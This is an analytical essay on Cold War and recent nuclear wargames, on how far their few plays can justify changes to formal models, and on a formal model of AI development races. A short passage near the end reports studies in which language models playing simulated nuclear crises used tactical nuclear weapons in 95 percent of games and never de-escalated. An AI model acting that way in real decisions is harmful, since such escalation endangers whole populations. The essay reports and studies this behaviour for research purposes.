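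Mistrust does not establish how Soviet leaders would have responded to eleven small shells. About four years after the game, American intelligence analysts judged in a top-secret estimate that Soviet leaders would try to strike first if they had convincing evidence that the United States was about to launch its strategic forces. The analysts added that those leaders would have to weigh the probable devastation of their homeland, since acting on such evidence could start a global nuclear war unnecessarily. The estimate fits Red's behaviour fairly well but does little to confirm it, because Red's players and the analysts drew on the same American picture of Soviet planning.

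*Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, a 1995 study, gives more direct evidence from interviews with other Soviet officers, which John Hines and colleagues collected for the Pentagon around the end of the Cold War. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on war planning, described a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister more than once whether this was definitely only an exercise. Hines and colleagues concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders.

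The officers also described a General Staff that came to prefer keeping a European war conventional, partly because it doubted that a nuclear one could stay limited. A real Soviet leadership might therefore have been slower than Red to start the war and much more frightened once the first shell exploded. But military planners who did not believe in limited nuclear war would have had few small nuclear responses ready. The American institute IDA found that nuclear use in the Warsaw Pact's exercises of the 1960s had usually begun early and at the same point as NATO's.

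So Red may have been too willing to fight but about right in how it answered NATO's first nuclear use. The interviews can't confirm that its nuclear response was realistic. Danilevich and his colleagues could describe the plans, but no Soviet leader ever had to decide whether to carry them out, and the trembling hand suggests that a leader might have departed from them. Officers who talked to Americans after the Cold War also had some reason to present their side as cautious.

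### Whether the game changed policy

Bracken writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many of the strategies, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons, because they found them irresponsible or far beyond what American forces could do. According to later accounts, the game also ended official interest in controlled escalation and turned the administration towards conventional forces and missile defence.

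Some of these ideas predate the game, which may have strengthened them but cannot have started them. Reagan said in a radio address on 17 April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, fourteen months before the main phase of the game. He announced his plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on 23 March 1983, while the organisers were still preparing. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander, was already campaigning in 1982 for stronger conventional forces so that he would not have to ask for nuclear weapons so early in a war.

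Official doctrine also persisted after the game. Flexible response remained NATO's strategy until 1991, and new American nuclear missiles began arriving in West Germany in November 1983. The Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, kept a modified form of horizontal escalation. It called for early operations against Soviet forces in distant seas as well as around Europe.

Launch on warning is the clearest case. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that George W. Bush, as a presidential candidate, warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert could create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launching under attack, but neither changed the missiles' quick-reaction posture. If Weinberger rejected launch on warning in the summer of 1983, either his decision was never applied to the missile force or it did not last.

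The claim about Weinberger himself is easier to believe. Bracken said elsewhere that the main lesson the secretary drew was that "we were woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis", because officials did not understand its dynamics. Weinberger could have learned this in June and applied it in later meetings without changing any published document. But Schelling had told him much the same thing before the game, and he agreed to spend weeks on the game, which suggests that he already partly believed it.

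Reagan's softer tone towards Moscow from early 1984 can't be credited to the game, because it has too many other possible causes. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. He also received a briefing on the real nuclear war plan that month. In his memoirs, he attributed his new view of Soviet fears to his dealings with Soviet leaders and with other heads of state who knew them.

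A better test would be to compare the Pentagon's classified planning guidance from before and after the summer of 1983. The comparison would show whether the language about limited strikes or prevailing in a long nuclear war changed, and whether anyone cited the game as the reason. Without such a document, the evidence for Proud Prophet's influence comes mostly from two men who helped run it.

### The Navy's long conventional war

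The Naval War College's Global War Game produced a very different war. The college held the game in Newport, Rhode Island, every summer from 1979 to 1988, and hundreds of officers and officials took part in the later years. From 1984, the games followed one long war between the superpowers, which remained mainly conventional. Each summer's players started roughly where the previous summer's had stopped.

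Both Newport and Proud Prophet had experienced American players, a Red team that tried to think like Soviet planners, and a war that began in Europe and spread around the world. The organisers' aims probably explain much of the difference in their results. The Navy wanted to know how its ships would be used in a long war and whether American industry could replace the losses, and a nuclear war in the first week would have left nothing to study. Proud Prophet's organisers wanted to test plans that included nuclear weapons. Each group got the kind of war it wanted to study, so neither result is good evidence of how likely a real war was to go nuclear.

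The two sets of games also bear on different questions. If a war in Europe had a 30 percent chance of going nuclear, and there was then an 80 percent chance that nobody could stop it, the overall chance of a general nuclear war would be 24 percent. The Newport games are about the first number. They suggest that informed players could fight for a long time without using nuclear weapons, at least when the organisers hoped they would.

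Proud Prophet is more informative about the chance of escalation after first nuclear use, since Weinberger ordered the nuclear shells fired and Red then had to respond. Its result would stand even if real governments had been far slower to fire the first shell. A planner who believed both sets of games would have spent money on holding the northern front with conventional weapons, and would have put little trust in any plan for what to do after the front broke.

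## Building models from games: SAFE and the RAND Strategy Assessment System

Most of the Cold War games did not lead anyone to rewrite a formal model. Two RAND projects came closer to doing this. In 1962, analysts played out ten years of a nuclear arms race, and RAND later compared the forces in the game with those the superpowers had built. In the 1980s, RAND replaced the human teams in a wargame with computer programs whose rules came partly from watching people play.

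### Ten years of an arms race

SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation) was a two-sided game that RAND played by hand six times in 1962. Each side had a policy, a budget and limited intelligence about the other. According to *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a declassified RAND report, the players decided over ten game years which weapons to develop, buy and deploy, and how to use them in a strike. The report mentions six documented cases, probably the same six plays, which covered a range of American objectives.

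SAFE's designers wanted only the rational strategic consequences of the policies, budgets and intelligence they had given each side, so nobody in the game imitated a Soviet marshal or an American admiral defending a budget. This made SAFE much closer to a formal race model than any crisis game was. Such a model usually gives each competitor a goal and some resources, then calculates its best response to the other.

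Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compare the forces from the game with the real ones. They note that RAND had played SAFE for orientation, not to make forecasts. They give four main reasons why the game and history diverged: governments changed their policies in unforeseen ways, new technology appeared, the game offered too few choices, and players developed and retired weapons unrealistically fast.

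The policy changes are partly a fault in the analysts' inputs to the game. Six plays with different American objectives could not all match one history. A fairer test would give the players the policies and budgets that the two governments adopted, and see whether they built roughly the forces that those governments built. But a race model that fixes each side's goals at the start will still fail if those goals change during the race. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and freeze their numbers of missile launchers.

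New technology can make a model count the wrong thing. Around 1970, the United States began deploying missiles with three separately aimed warheads. A model that counted missiles would have shown no change when one of these replaced a single-warhead missile.

The short menu is the usual weakness of a rigid game, but the unrealistic speed may matter more for race models. Brown and Paxson say that SAFE ignored normal delays and the secondary jobs that armed forces find for ageing weapons. To use invented numbers, if getting ahead costs a government 30 and each year of being ahead is worth 10, a lead that lasts one year is worth less than it costs. If the rival takes five years to catch up, the lead is worth 50, so the government should race. Both sides have the same aims in each case, but a model without delays would predict restraint even when catching up takes five years.

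Delays also force each side to respond to forecasts. If a new missile takes four years to build, a government has to base its order on the force it expects its rival to have by then. If the forecast is too high, the extra missiles arrive anyway, and the rival then has a real reason to respond. RAND's analysts knew that organisations could be slow, since the declassified report lists bureaucratic efficiency among the things they varied, but they apparently did not simulate the delays.

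Theorists have studied how players reason about their opponent more than any other part of a race, and none of the four reasons is that the players did this badly. This supports the theorists only mildly, because some of the unforeseen policy changes may have been reactions to the rival that a better account of its reasoning would have predicted.

### Why the Pentagon wanted machine players

Brown and Paxson ended with suggestions for a partly automated planning game. By 1979 the Defense Department had decided that its analysis of nuclear strategy was too often shallow, and it asked for a fundamentally new approach. In April 1980 RAND began work on what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System, with money from the Defense Nuclear Agency and from Andrew Marshall's office at the Pentagon.

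*The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) reports that the sponsors liked wargames because they placed a nuclear strike inside a larger war, with allies, operational problems and two sides with different goals, all of which modellers tended to leave out. But the sponsors disliked that human games were slow and undisciplined, covered one scenario at a time, and could not be reproduced. *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) adds that the reasons for a machine player's moves would be explicit, so people could argue about them.

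William Jones, who had designed RAND's three escalating crisis games in the 1960s, helped originate the idea. The listed contributors also include a Robert Levine, presumably the one who argued in 1964 that such games were poor evidence.

The system had a program for each role in a wargame. A Red Agent and a Blue Agent made the superpowers' decisions. Two more programs did most of Control's work. A Scenario Agent determined whether other countries would offer bases or join the war, and a Force Agent calculated the results of combat. People could still take over any role.

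At each decision, the Red or Blue program assessed the situation, adjusted its assumptions about the enemy, projected possible outcomes, and chose an objective and a strategy. It could then test the strategy in a smaller game inside the main one, and choose again if the test went badly. The smaller game relied on a model of the opponent, and that model could be wrong. For example, an analyst could have Blue plan on the assumption that Red would stop after a limited nuclear strike, while the Red in the main game hit back. This is more or less what happened to the human players in Proud Prophet.

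### How a decision rule worked

The programs consisted largely of if-then statements. Schwabe explains in *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (1985) that the programmers wrote many of these statements so that people could read them and a computer could run them. A simple rule might be "if Soviet strategic forces have dispersed, then American strategic warning is high".

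Paul Davis, who directed the project, gives fuller examples in his 1989 study of why a leader might start a nuclear war, *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*. The table below simplifies some lines from the rules for a mainstream leader who is at war but not yet desperate. "Launch under attack" means getting ready to fire as soon as an enemy attack is detected.

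| How much striking first helps the country survive | Chance that the enemy will strike first | How much retaliation suffers from going second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Very high | High | Do not strike |
| Very little | Very high | Very high | Launch under attack |
| Little | High or very high | High or very high | Launch under attack |
| Mixed | Very high | High or very high | Strike first |
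| High or very high | Very high | Any | Strike first |

When an enemy attack seems almost certain, a leader with some hope of survival strikes first, but one who thinks survival is hopeless either way does not.

Other tables describe how different people might reach that judgement. Suppose a leader's advisers say that striking first would do very little for survival in the worst case, little in the expected case, and a great deal in the best case. Davis's conservative would rate this as very bad and his optimist as mixed. If those ratings go in the first column and the other two columns are both "very high", then with the same weapons and the same advice, the conservative prepares to launch under attack and the optimist starts a nuclear war.

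RAND therefore wrote several versions of each side, called Ivans and Sams, with different temperaments, values and views of the enemy. Davis thought that more research would never settle how leaders would reason, so the analysts had to vary the leader. A strategy that worked against only one Ivan would depend on the real Soviet leaders resembling that Ivan. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989), a workshop talk, describes using alternative models of the Soviet side to assess flexible response, the NATO doctrine that Proud Prophet had tested.

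### What fear and misperception changed

Analysts in the 1980s usually judged the danger of a nuclear first strike with exchange calculations, which estimated what each side would have left if it struck first and if it struck second. They took a large difference as an incentive to attack. Davis had often used such calculations and thought them valuable for comparing weapons programmes, but he objected to treating them as a guide to what a leader would do in a crisis.

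He started by writing nine short stories about how a first strike might happen, drawing on history, fiction, strategic theory, wargames and conversations with nuclear planners. In one, a submarine captain hears that his country is under attack, loses contact and fires, although the attack was only a small demonstration. In another, faulty warning data makes a demonstration strike look like the start of an all-out attack. In a third, a leader expects to lose but fears that his communications will fail before he can retaliate, so he fires first to be sure of destroying the enemy. Very few of the nine leaders think they will gain anything, and most act from desperation or fatalism.

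This weakened the inference that if neither side can disarm the other, neither has a reason to strike. Davis's test for when a first strike would make sense amounts to Ellsberg's critical risk. If peace is worth 0, striking first −100 and striking second −105, a leader should wait unless the chance that the other side will attack is above 100/105, or about 95 percent.

An exchange calculation helps estimate the −100 and the −105. But a desperate leader might fix on the best case and rate going first at −60 instead of −100. The critical risk then falls to 60/105, or about 57 percent, without any change in the forces. Fear, or a habit of ignoring evidence that doesn't fit, can also raise the leader's estimate of the chance of attack. The forces can therefore look stable in the calculation while the crisis is becoming very dangerous.

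Exchange calculations can exaggerate the danger too. Davis made up a chart like those officers might show a president, in which striking second reduced the damage to one group of enemy targets by 40 percentage points. But the president might think that either attack would do more than enough damage, and that enemy retaliation would ruin his own country either way. The benefit of striking first would then be close to zero. Davis wanted staffs to prepare charts showing casualties at home and the uncertainty in those estimates.

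The policy conclusions also changed. Davis still wanted weapons that could survive an attack, but he gave more attention to keeping leaders alive and in contact with their forces. A leader who expects to be cut off has a reason to fire early. Davis also criticised plans to kill enemy leaders or destroy missiles within minutes. These goals are easier to achieve in a first strike, so officers who treat them as requirements may press for one.

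The study does not show how likely any of this is. Davis called it a think piece and based its conclusions on the stories, the psychological literature and the structure of the rules, without running the full computer system. His best evidence from outside the stories is the record of Japanese leaders in 1941, who acknowledged that they could hardly expect the United States to surrender but attacked anyway, partly because they believed war was inevitable. Their decision shows that fatalism can help start a war, though they did not face nuclear retaliation.

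Davis kept to this approach in later work. In *Nuclear use cases for contemplating crisis and conflict on the Korean peninsula*, he and Bennett again consider fear, fatalism and a leader's health, and decline to estimate probabilities.

### Where human players came in

Davis lists the behaviour of senior people in realistic wargames as one source of rules, along with logic, seminars, memoirs, the history of crises, research on decision-making and everyday experience. He also used small seminar games, in which players had to agree on the main variables and fill in the decision tables. Repeated seminars about launch under attack produced very similar tables. The players could agree on what mattered even when they disagreed about what to do, and they found some important variables that everyone had overlooked.

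That is probably the best Cold War example of human play improving a formal model. Play exposed variables missing from the model, which even a few games can do well. The similar tables are weaker evidence that these were the right variables, because the organisers and many of the ideas were the same each time.

Human games could supply only a small part of what the programs needed. Davis says that one scenario corresponds roughly to one line of a decision table. The table for the mainstream leader has three variables with five levels each, or 125 combinations. A game that takes weeks may show what one team does in one of them, and whoever writes the table has to fill in the rest by reasoning from that leader's supposed temperament.

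In *A Design for War Prevention Games*, Kahan, Jones and Darilek (1985) started instead with a model of how the superpowers behave in a crisis, designed a human game around it, and planned to use the data from play to refine their hypotheses. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, report that the prototype had raised some very challenging problems about how to combine people and programs in one game.

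### Whose beliefs the rules contained

A program playing Red does what some American analyst thinks a Soviet leader would do. Davis largely accepted this objection. He wrote that nobody was an expert on decisions in a nuclear war, and that no one could validate the models by comparing them with events. A human Red team has the same problem, since its members are usually American too, but they can think of something new during the game.

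The programs had much less freedom, because Red and Blue could choose only among war plans that military experts had written in advance. Each had access to the other's full set of plans but not to its choice. Neither could produce a plan that the experts hadn't thought of, which was the kind of surprise Schelling valued most in a game. SAFE's short list of options had caused the same problem two decades earlier.

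*Roles and Phases in Superpower Deterrence and Escalation Control* (Schwabe, 1990) used seminars and a human game with Pentagon officials to develop three roles that a superpower might play: a True Believer in a struggle between ideologies, a Competitor pursuing national interests, and a Stabilizer trying to contain risks. Schwabe had meant to add these roles to the decision programs. But the Cold War was ending, and he reported that, after the changes of the past year, the programs needed significant additions before this would be useful.

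But anybody can read a written rule and change it. When General LeMay complained that the umpires in the SIGMA games gave air power too little weight, nobody could rerun the game to find out whether that had affected the result. With a program, he could have doubled the damage from bombing and played the same war again. If Hanoi still refused to give in, the weight given to air power would not have explained the result. RAND's 1954 game also had written rules, so readers can still find the odd one that made a second hydrogen bomb almost harmless.

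This reply is partly right. Varying a rule helps to locate a disagreement, but it cannot show which version is true, and it explores only the possibilities the authors have listed. Inspection also takes work. One Sam had about 15,000 lines of code, and although the system printed an explanation of each decision, few generals would have read the code or the explanations.

Around 1990, Niblack and Kanter tried to create a crisis game with human players that organisers could rerun with one variable changed, as they could a computer program. They wanted to use it to test hypotheses about managing crises, whereas most political-military games served to train officials or practise procedures. But returning players remember what happened the first time, and new players bring different temperaments, so a different ending may have nothing to do with the variable that changed.

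## What a small number of games can establish about a model

The players in the Berlin games of 1961 were much calmer than theories of crisis predicted, while those in Proud Prophet in 1983 escalated far past the point where a war was supposed to stop under NATO's doctrine. Someone correcting the strategists' models would make the players in them more cautious based on the Berlin games, but less cautious based on Proud Prophet.

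Both results could be right, because the same officials could be very reluctant to fire the first nuclear weapon and unable to stop once someone had. But the games differed in many other ways, some of which may explain the results just as well.

### Three designs compared

| | Berlin games, 1961 | RAND's three crisis games, by 1964 | Proud Prophet, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence at the start | A military step imminent or just taken | Red had changed the status quo or was exploiting a local quarrel | Red soon invaded West Germany |
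| Standing doctrine | None, since each team looked for its own best strategy | Blue had publicly promised to defend the area | NATO's real doctrine and a modified American war plan |
| Channels between the sides | Only through Control | Notes and a hotline, both screened by Control | A hotline that neither side trusted |
| Length | Three or four days each | From two afternoons to two weeks | Twelve days over seven weeks |
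| Players | Mostly middle-ranking officials | Mostly RAND analysts | More than 200 people, with the defense secretary deciding for Blue |
| What the organisers wanted | A fight to study | A crisis that kept going | A test of the war plans |
| Result | No nuclear use | Fast escalation | General nuclear war |

The Berlin games and Proud Prophet differ in nearly every row, so we can't tell from those two alone which difference mattered. Other comparisons rule out a few simple answers. Control tried hard to start a fight in the Berlin games and failed, so Control's wishes aren't enough to produce a war. Length doesn't explain much either, since RAND's North Flank Exercise escalated in two afternoons while its political game of April 1956 stayed peaceful for a month.

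The choice of players probably matters, since Pauly found that students were less cautious than officials, but it can't be the whole explanation. RAND's analysts played peacefully in the mid-1950s but escalated in the 1960s, and the real secretary of defense ordered the first nuclear shells in Proud Prophet. Communication was poor in all three episodes. This may have made escalation easier in the later games, but it did not have that effect in Berlin.

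The record isn't enough to separate the effects of the two remaining factors, the violence at the start and the doctrine. The players in Proud Prophet faced a Soviet invasion and also had war plans full of nuclear options. The war in the Navy's Newport games stayed mainly conventional, but the organisers had wanted that, so those games don't settle the question. To separate the two factors, the organisers of these games would have had to give similar players the same invasion with and without the nuclear plans, and none of them did.

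### What one result is worth

In a paper in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the analyst John Hanley compares one play of a wargame to one baseball game, which nobody can use to predict the score of the next. If a wargame is played once and ends in nuclear war, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of that outcome in the game runs from about 2.5 to 100 percent.

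Hanley still values single plays, because the players discuss many branches they don't take and may discover what the outcome depends on. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, makes a similar case for free-form games. He considers them the hardest type to control technically and the most likely to produce new insights. A single play can show that a model lacks an option, because the option only has to come up once.

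A single result can also be strong evidence against a model that treats the outcome as nearly impossible. Suppose an optimist thinks a limited nuclear strike has a 1 percent chance of leading to general war, and a pessimist thinks the chance is 50 percent. If a game is a fair test, it is 50 times as likely to end in general war if the pessimist is right as it is if the optimist is right. Someone who had thought the optimist 50 times as likely to be right should, after one game that ends in general war, consider the two equally likely to be right.

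But suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the game's design would have produced general war whether the optimist or the pessimist is right. General war in one game then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406 if the optimist is right, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the pessimist is. It favours the pessimist by a factor of only 1.7, which should change hardly anyone's mind. Playing the same game again doesn't help. Three general wars in three plays would favour the pessimist by a factor of only 1.2, because a slanted design would produce general war every time.

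### How little 26 games narrow the range

Pauly's 26 games are a larger sample, but still too small to estimate precisely how often players use nuclear weapons. If players had used them in two of the games, the observed rate would be 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 25 percent. At a true rate of 1 percent, there would be about a 3 percent chance of nuclear use in two or more of the 26 games, and at a true rate of 25 percent, about the same chance of use in two or fewer.

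This calculation assumes that the games were alike and independent, but they were neither. Ludvik complained that readers can't tell how severe most of the scenarios were. If only half of the games gave anyone a reason to consider nuclear weapons, and both uses came from that half, the interval for those games widens to about 2 to 45 percent.

Many of the games, like RAND's three crisis games, shared organisers, players and assumptions. Statisticians account for this overlap by calculating how many independent cases a sample is equivalent to. With a fairly modest correlation of 0.2 between any two games, 26 games are equivalent to 26/(1 + 25 × 0.2), or a little over four. Four independent games without any nuclear use would still be compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 60 percent.

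### How games mislead

Ludvik notes that decision makers might behave differently in a wargame because they know nobody will die, but it is hard to say in which direction. Some may fire more readily because the victims are imaginary, and others may hold back because their colleagues are watching. If the lack of real stakes mostly makes people reckless, the calm in the Berlin games is stronger evidence of how people would act in a real crisis, and the destruction in Proud Prophet is weaker evidence. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) emphasises the "ecological validity" of wargames, meaning how closely the setting resembles the one in which people really decide. A realistic setting makes players take the problem seriously, but it can't make them fear for their lives.

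Control is easier to address. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that umpires can push a game towards a result its sponsor wants, perhaps to justify a particular programme. Downes-Martin and colleagues, a group of experienced wargamers, recommend that sponsors play Red and never play Blue or act as umpires. They also insist that Blue be able to lose. Proud Prophet broke the first rule, since Weinberger sponsored the game and made Blue's largest decisions. SIGMA II-64 came closer to following it, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs led Red.

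The working group also borrows a list of conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected exact replication. Many honest people who run wargames work under the same conditions, which is a reason to have outsiders review a game before and after play, as the group suggests.

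Even careful writers remember wargames selectively. Hanley credits early games at the Naval War College with predicting the outcome of the Russo-Japanese War, and a Pentagon game with anticipating the Tet offensive in Vietnam. He also describes a Navy game of February 1990 about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, which took place that August. These cases are impressive, but he gives no comparable count of games that anticipated events that never happened. He does admit that the Naval War College's games before the Second World War missed kamikazes and radar.

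### Repeating one game 115 times

Researchers have recently tried to solve several of these problems by running the same game many times and changing one thing. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how the ability to hack an enemy's nuclear command system affects the danger of nuclear war. They had 580 players in 115 teams respond to a crisis between two invented nuclear powers of equal strength.

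Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, "Other State" stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Each time, the team wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions. The session took about three hours.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a cyber attack that would probably stop Other State from firing its nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning they learned that Other State could do this to them. Others had both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical words, including the uncertainty about how long the effect would last.

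Vulnerable teams were not the quickest to use nuclear weapons, although a Cold War theory tested in the games implied that they would be. Davis had argued at RAND that a leader who expects to lose contact with his forces has a reason to fire early. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. The rate in the second was 21 percent for teams with only an exploit, 11 percent for teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, and zero for the rest. Many vulnerable players said they had held back because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

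If the conditions were about equal in size, 21 percent is only about six teams and 11 percent about three, so the difference could easily be chance. But if having an exploit had no effect, the probability that all nine or so of these teams would come from the half that had one is about 1 in 500.

Confidence in the exploit seems to have led teams to plan attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario described such attacks, 39 included the cyber attack. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Some vulnerable teams planned to fix their weakness even though the researchers had told them that nobody knew how.

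Some teams dealt with their vulnerability by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch, which made an accidental war more likely. In a model whose only options are to strike or wait, those teams would still count as restrained.

The Cold War games left open whether the starting level of violence matters when the players stay the same. The experiment helps answer this because the same teams generally played both scenarios. The share of teams that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33 percent in the milder scenario to 81 percent in the more violent one. This suggests that the starting level of violence does matter, but every team played the milder scenario first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed.

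To make the teams comparable, the researchers removed the opponent and the umpires. This prevented Control from steering play, but it also removed the interaction that Schelling thought only a game could produce. A team that trusted its exploit never found out whether it worked or how Other State would respond, so the experiment can't test what happened in Proud Prophet after the first shells landed. Players did pay more attention than people who took a survey version, since 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of survey takers.

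### Why the rates disagree

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) describes an online game with automated rules. Three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, competed against each other for territory and resources over five rounds. The researchers added smaller, more precise nuclear weapons to 216 of the 425 games to test whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely, a long-disputed question.

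They found almost no effect. The estimated odds of nuclear use rose by 2 percent, well within the range of chance. Even 425 games leave much uncertainty, though. Their regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games without the smaller weapons. Given the margin of error, adding the smaller weapons could have lowered that share to about 64 percent or raised it to about 81 percent. In a survey that posed similar choices, the smaller weapons did significantly increase nuclear use, so the result depended on the method.

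The 73 percent is far above the 9 percent that Schneider and colleagues found in their tenser scenario, and neither figure estimates the chance of a real nuclear war. Reddie and Goldblum's players competed for a score, and many came from a university laboratory or an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They also knew which round was the last, so they could fire in it without fear of a reply. Excluding it lowers the rate to about 61 percent, but also removes one of the opportunities to fire.

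Results from games about Taiwan differ in much the same way. In *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a game of a war with China 15 times, and three plays ended in general nuclear war. Fang (2024) reports that eight plays involved nuclear weapons and that China used them first in seven of those. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five plays. With so few plays, the interval for the rate of nuclear use is about 27 to 79 percent, and for general nuclear war about 4 to 48 percent.

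By contrast, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two other Taiwan games in which there was little pressure to use nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* draws on a single exercise, which introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, and concludes that the escalation could be contained below a large-scale exchange. One exercise can support the claim that containment is possible, but it can't establish how often containment would succeed, which a planner needs to know.

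Cancian and Heginbotham's most useful finding is that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. This may also help explain the calm in the Berlin games, where neither team was losing a war. A modeller can use a condition like that without relying on the 15 plays for an accurate overall rate of nuclear use.

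### When language models play

Language models make it easier to repeat a game many times. The Heritage Foundation extended its exercise to 100 runs, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 controlled both sides and the political and military assumptions varied at random. These runs can show how GPT-5.1 responds to different assumptions. But GPT-5.1 was the only player in all of them, which is a more extreme form of the problem with the Cold War games, where the same circle of Americans played both Red and Blue.

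Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) caution, as Payne does, that such games provide data about language models, not people. They suspect that the models escalate partly because they learned from writers such as Schelling and Kahn, who wrote far more about threats than about backing down. If so, using these games to check deterrence theory would be partly circular.

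*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tested how far language models differ from people by giving six models and a group of business students the same briefings and options in four crisis simulations. But a model that matched the students would not necessarily match senior officials.

### When a result should change a model

In the 2025 conference talk *Admitting What we Know*, Banks points out that most wargames have loose rules and few repetitions and can't meet the standards of a controlled experiment. Banks also reports the criticism that these standards define science too narrowly. The criticism seems fair, because how much evidence a modeller needs depends on what the game is supposed to change.

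A single game is enough to justify adding a missing option or actor to a model, if someone confirms that it exists outside the game. The blockade of Cuba would have passed that check. In the 2023 experiment, teams invented cyber attacks without evidence that they possessed such a weapon. Those attacks would fail the check, so a modeller should include them only as something leaders may wrongly believe they can carry out.

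One play can also justify giving up a near-certain belief if the players made the decisive choice themselves and the game's design pushed them towards the opposite choice. DETEX meets this condition, because its players rejected nuclear weapons in a game built to favour using them. RAND's South Flank Exercise does not, because Control kept the crisis going after Red was willing to settle.

Changing a probability or a payoff in a model takes much more evidence. The result should recur with different organisers and players, preferably in games that vary the factor in question, and it should agree with evidence from outside the games. One candidate for such a change is the weight that models give to having the larger nuclear arsenal. Ferguson saw no sign that America's lead made Blue bolder in the Berlin games. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear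 Arsenal* reports that the Chinese teams in the 15 Taiwan plays did not factor American superiority into their calculations about deterrence.

These games were played more than sixty years apart, with different players and scenarios, so their agreement is some evidence. It justifies trying a lower weight to see whether a model's conclusions change. Setting the weight to zero would go too far, because neither comparison varied the size of the arsenals. An organiser could vary it by giving half the teams in the Taiwan game an America with no nuclear advantage.

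## What the cases suggest for formal models of AI races

The best-known formal model of an AI race is only a few pages long, so its assumptions are easy to compare with what people did in the Cold War games. The model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Precautions make a team's AI safer but slow the team down. Competition can push every team to skimp on precautions and, more surprisingly, the danger can grow when the teams know more about each other.

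### A race between two teams

Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

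A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That is a small advantage if capabilities range up to 10, and usually a decisive one if they range up to 0.1.

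Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, µ is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.005. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to lower its safety level, and the risk of disaster is zero.

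If each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. A weak team takes bigger risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Averaged over all possible races, the chance of disaster is one in three.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can work out how much safety it can choose without losing the race. Suppose it leads by 0.5. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win with a level just under 0.1, and would then have almost a 10 percent chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore chooses 0.5. The rival could now win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The average chance of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42 percent.

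Two particular races show where the danger comes from:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all races | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Seeing the rival's capability makes a close race more dangerous, but a leader that can see it is far ahead has no need to take risks.

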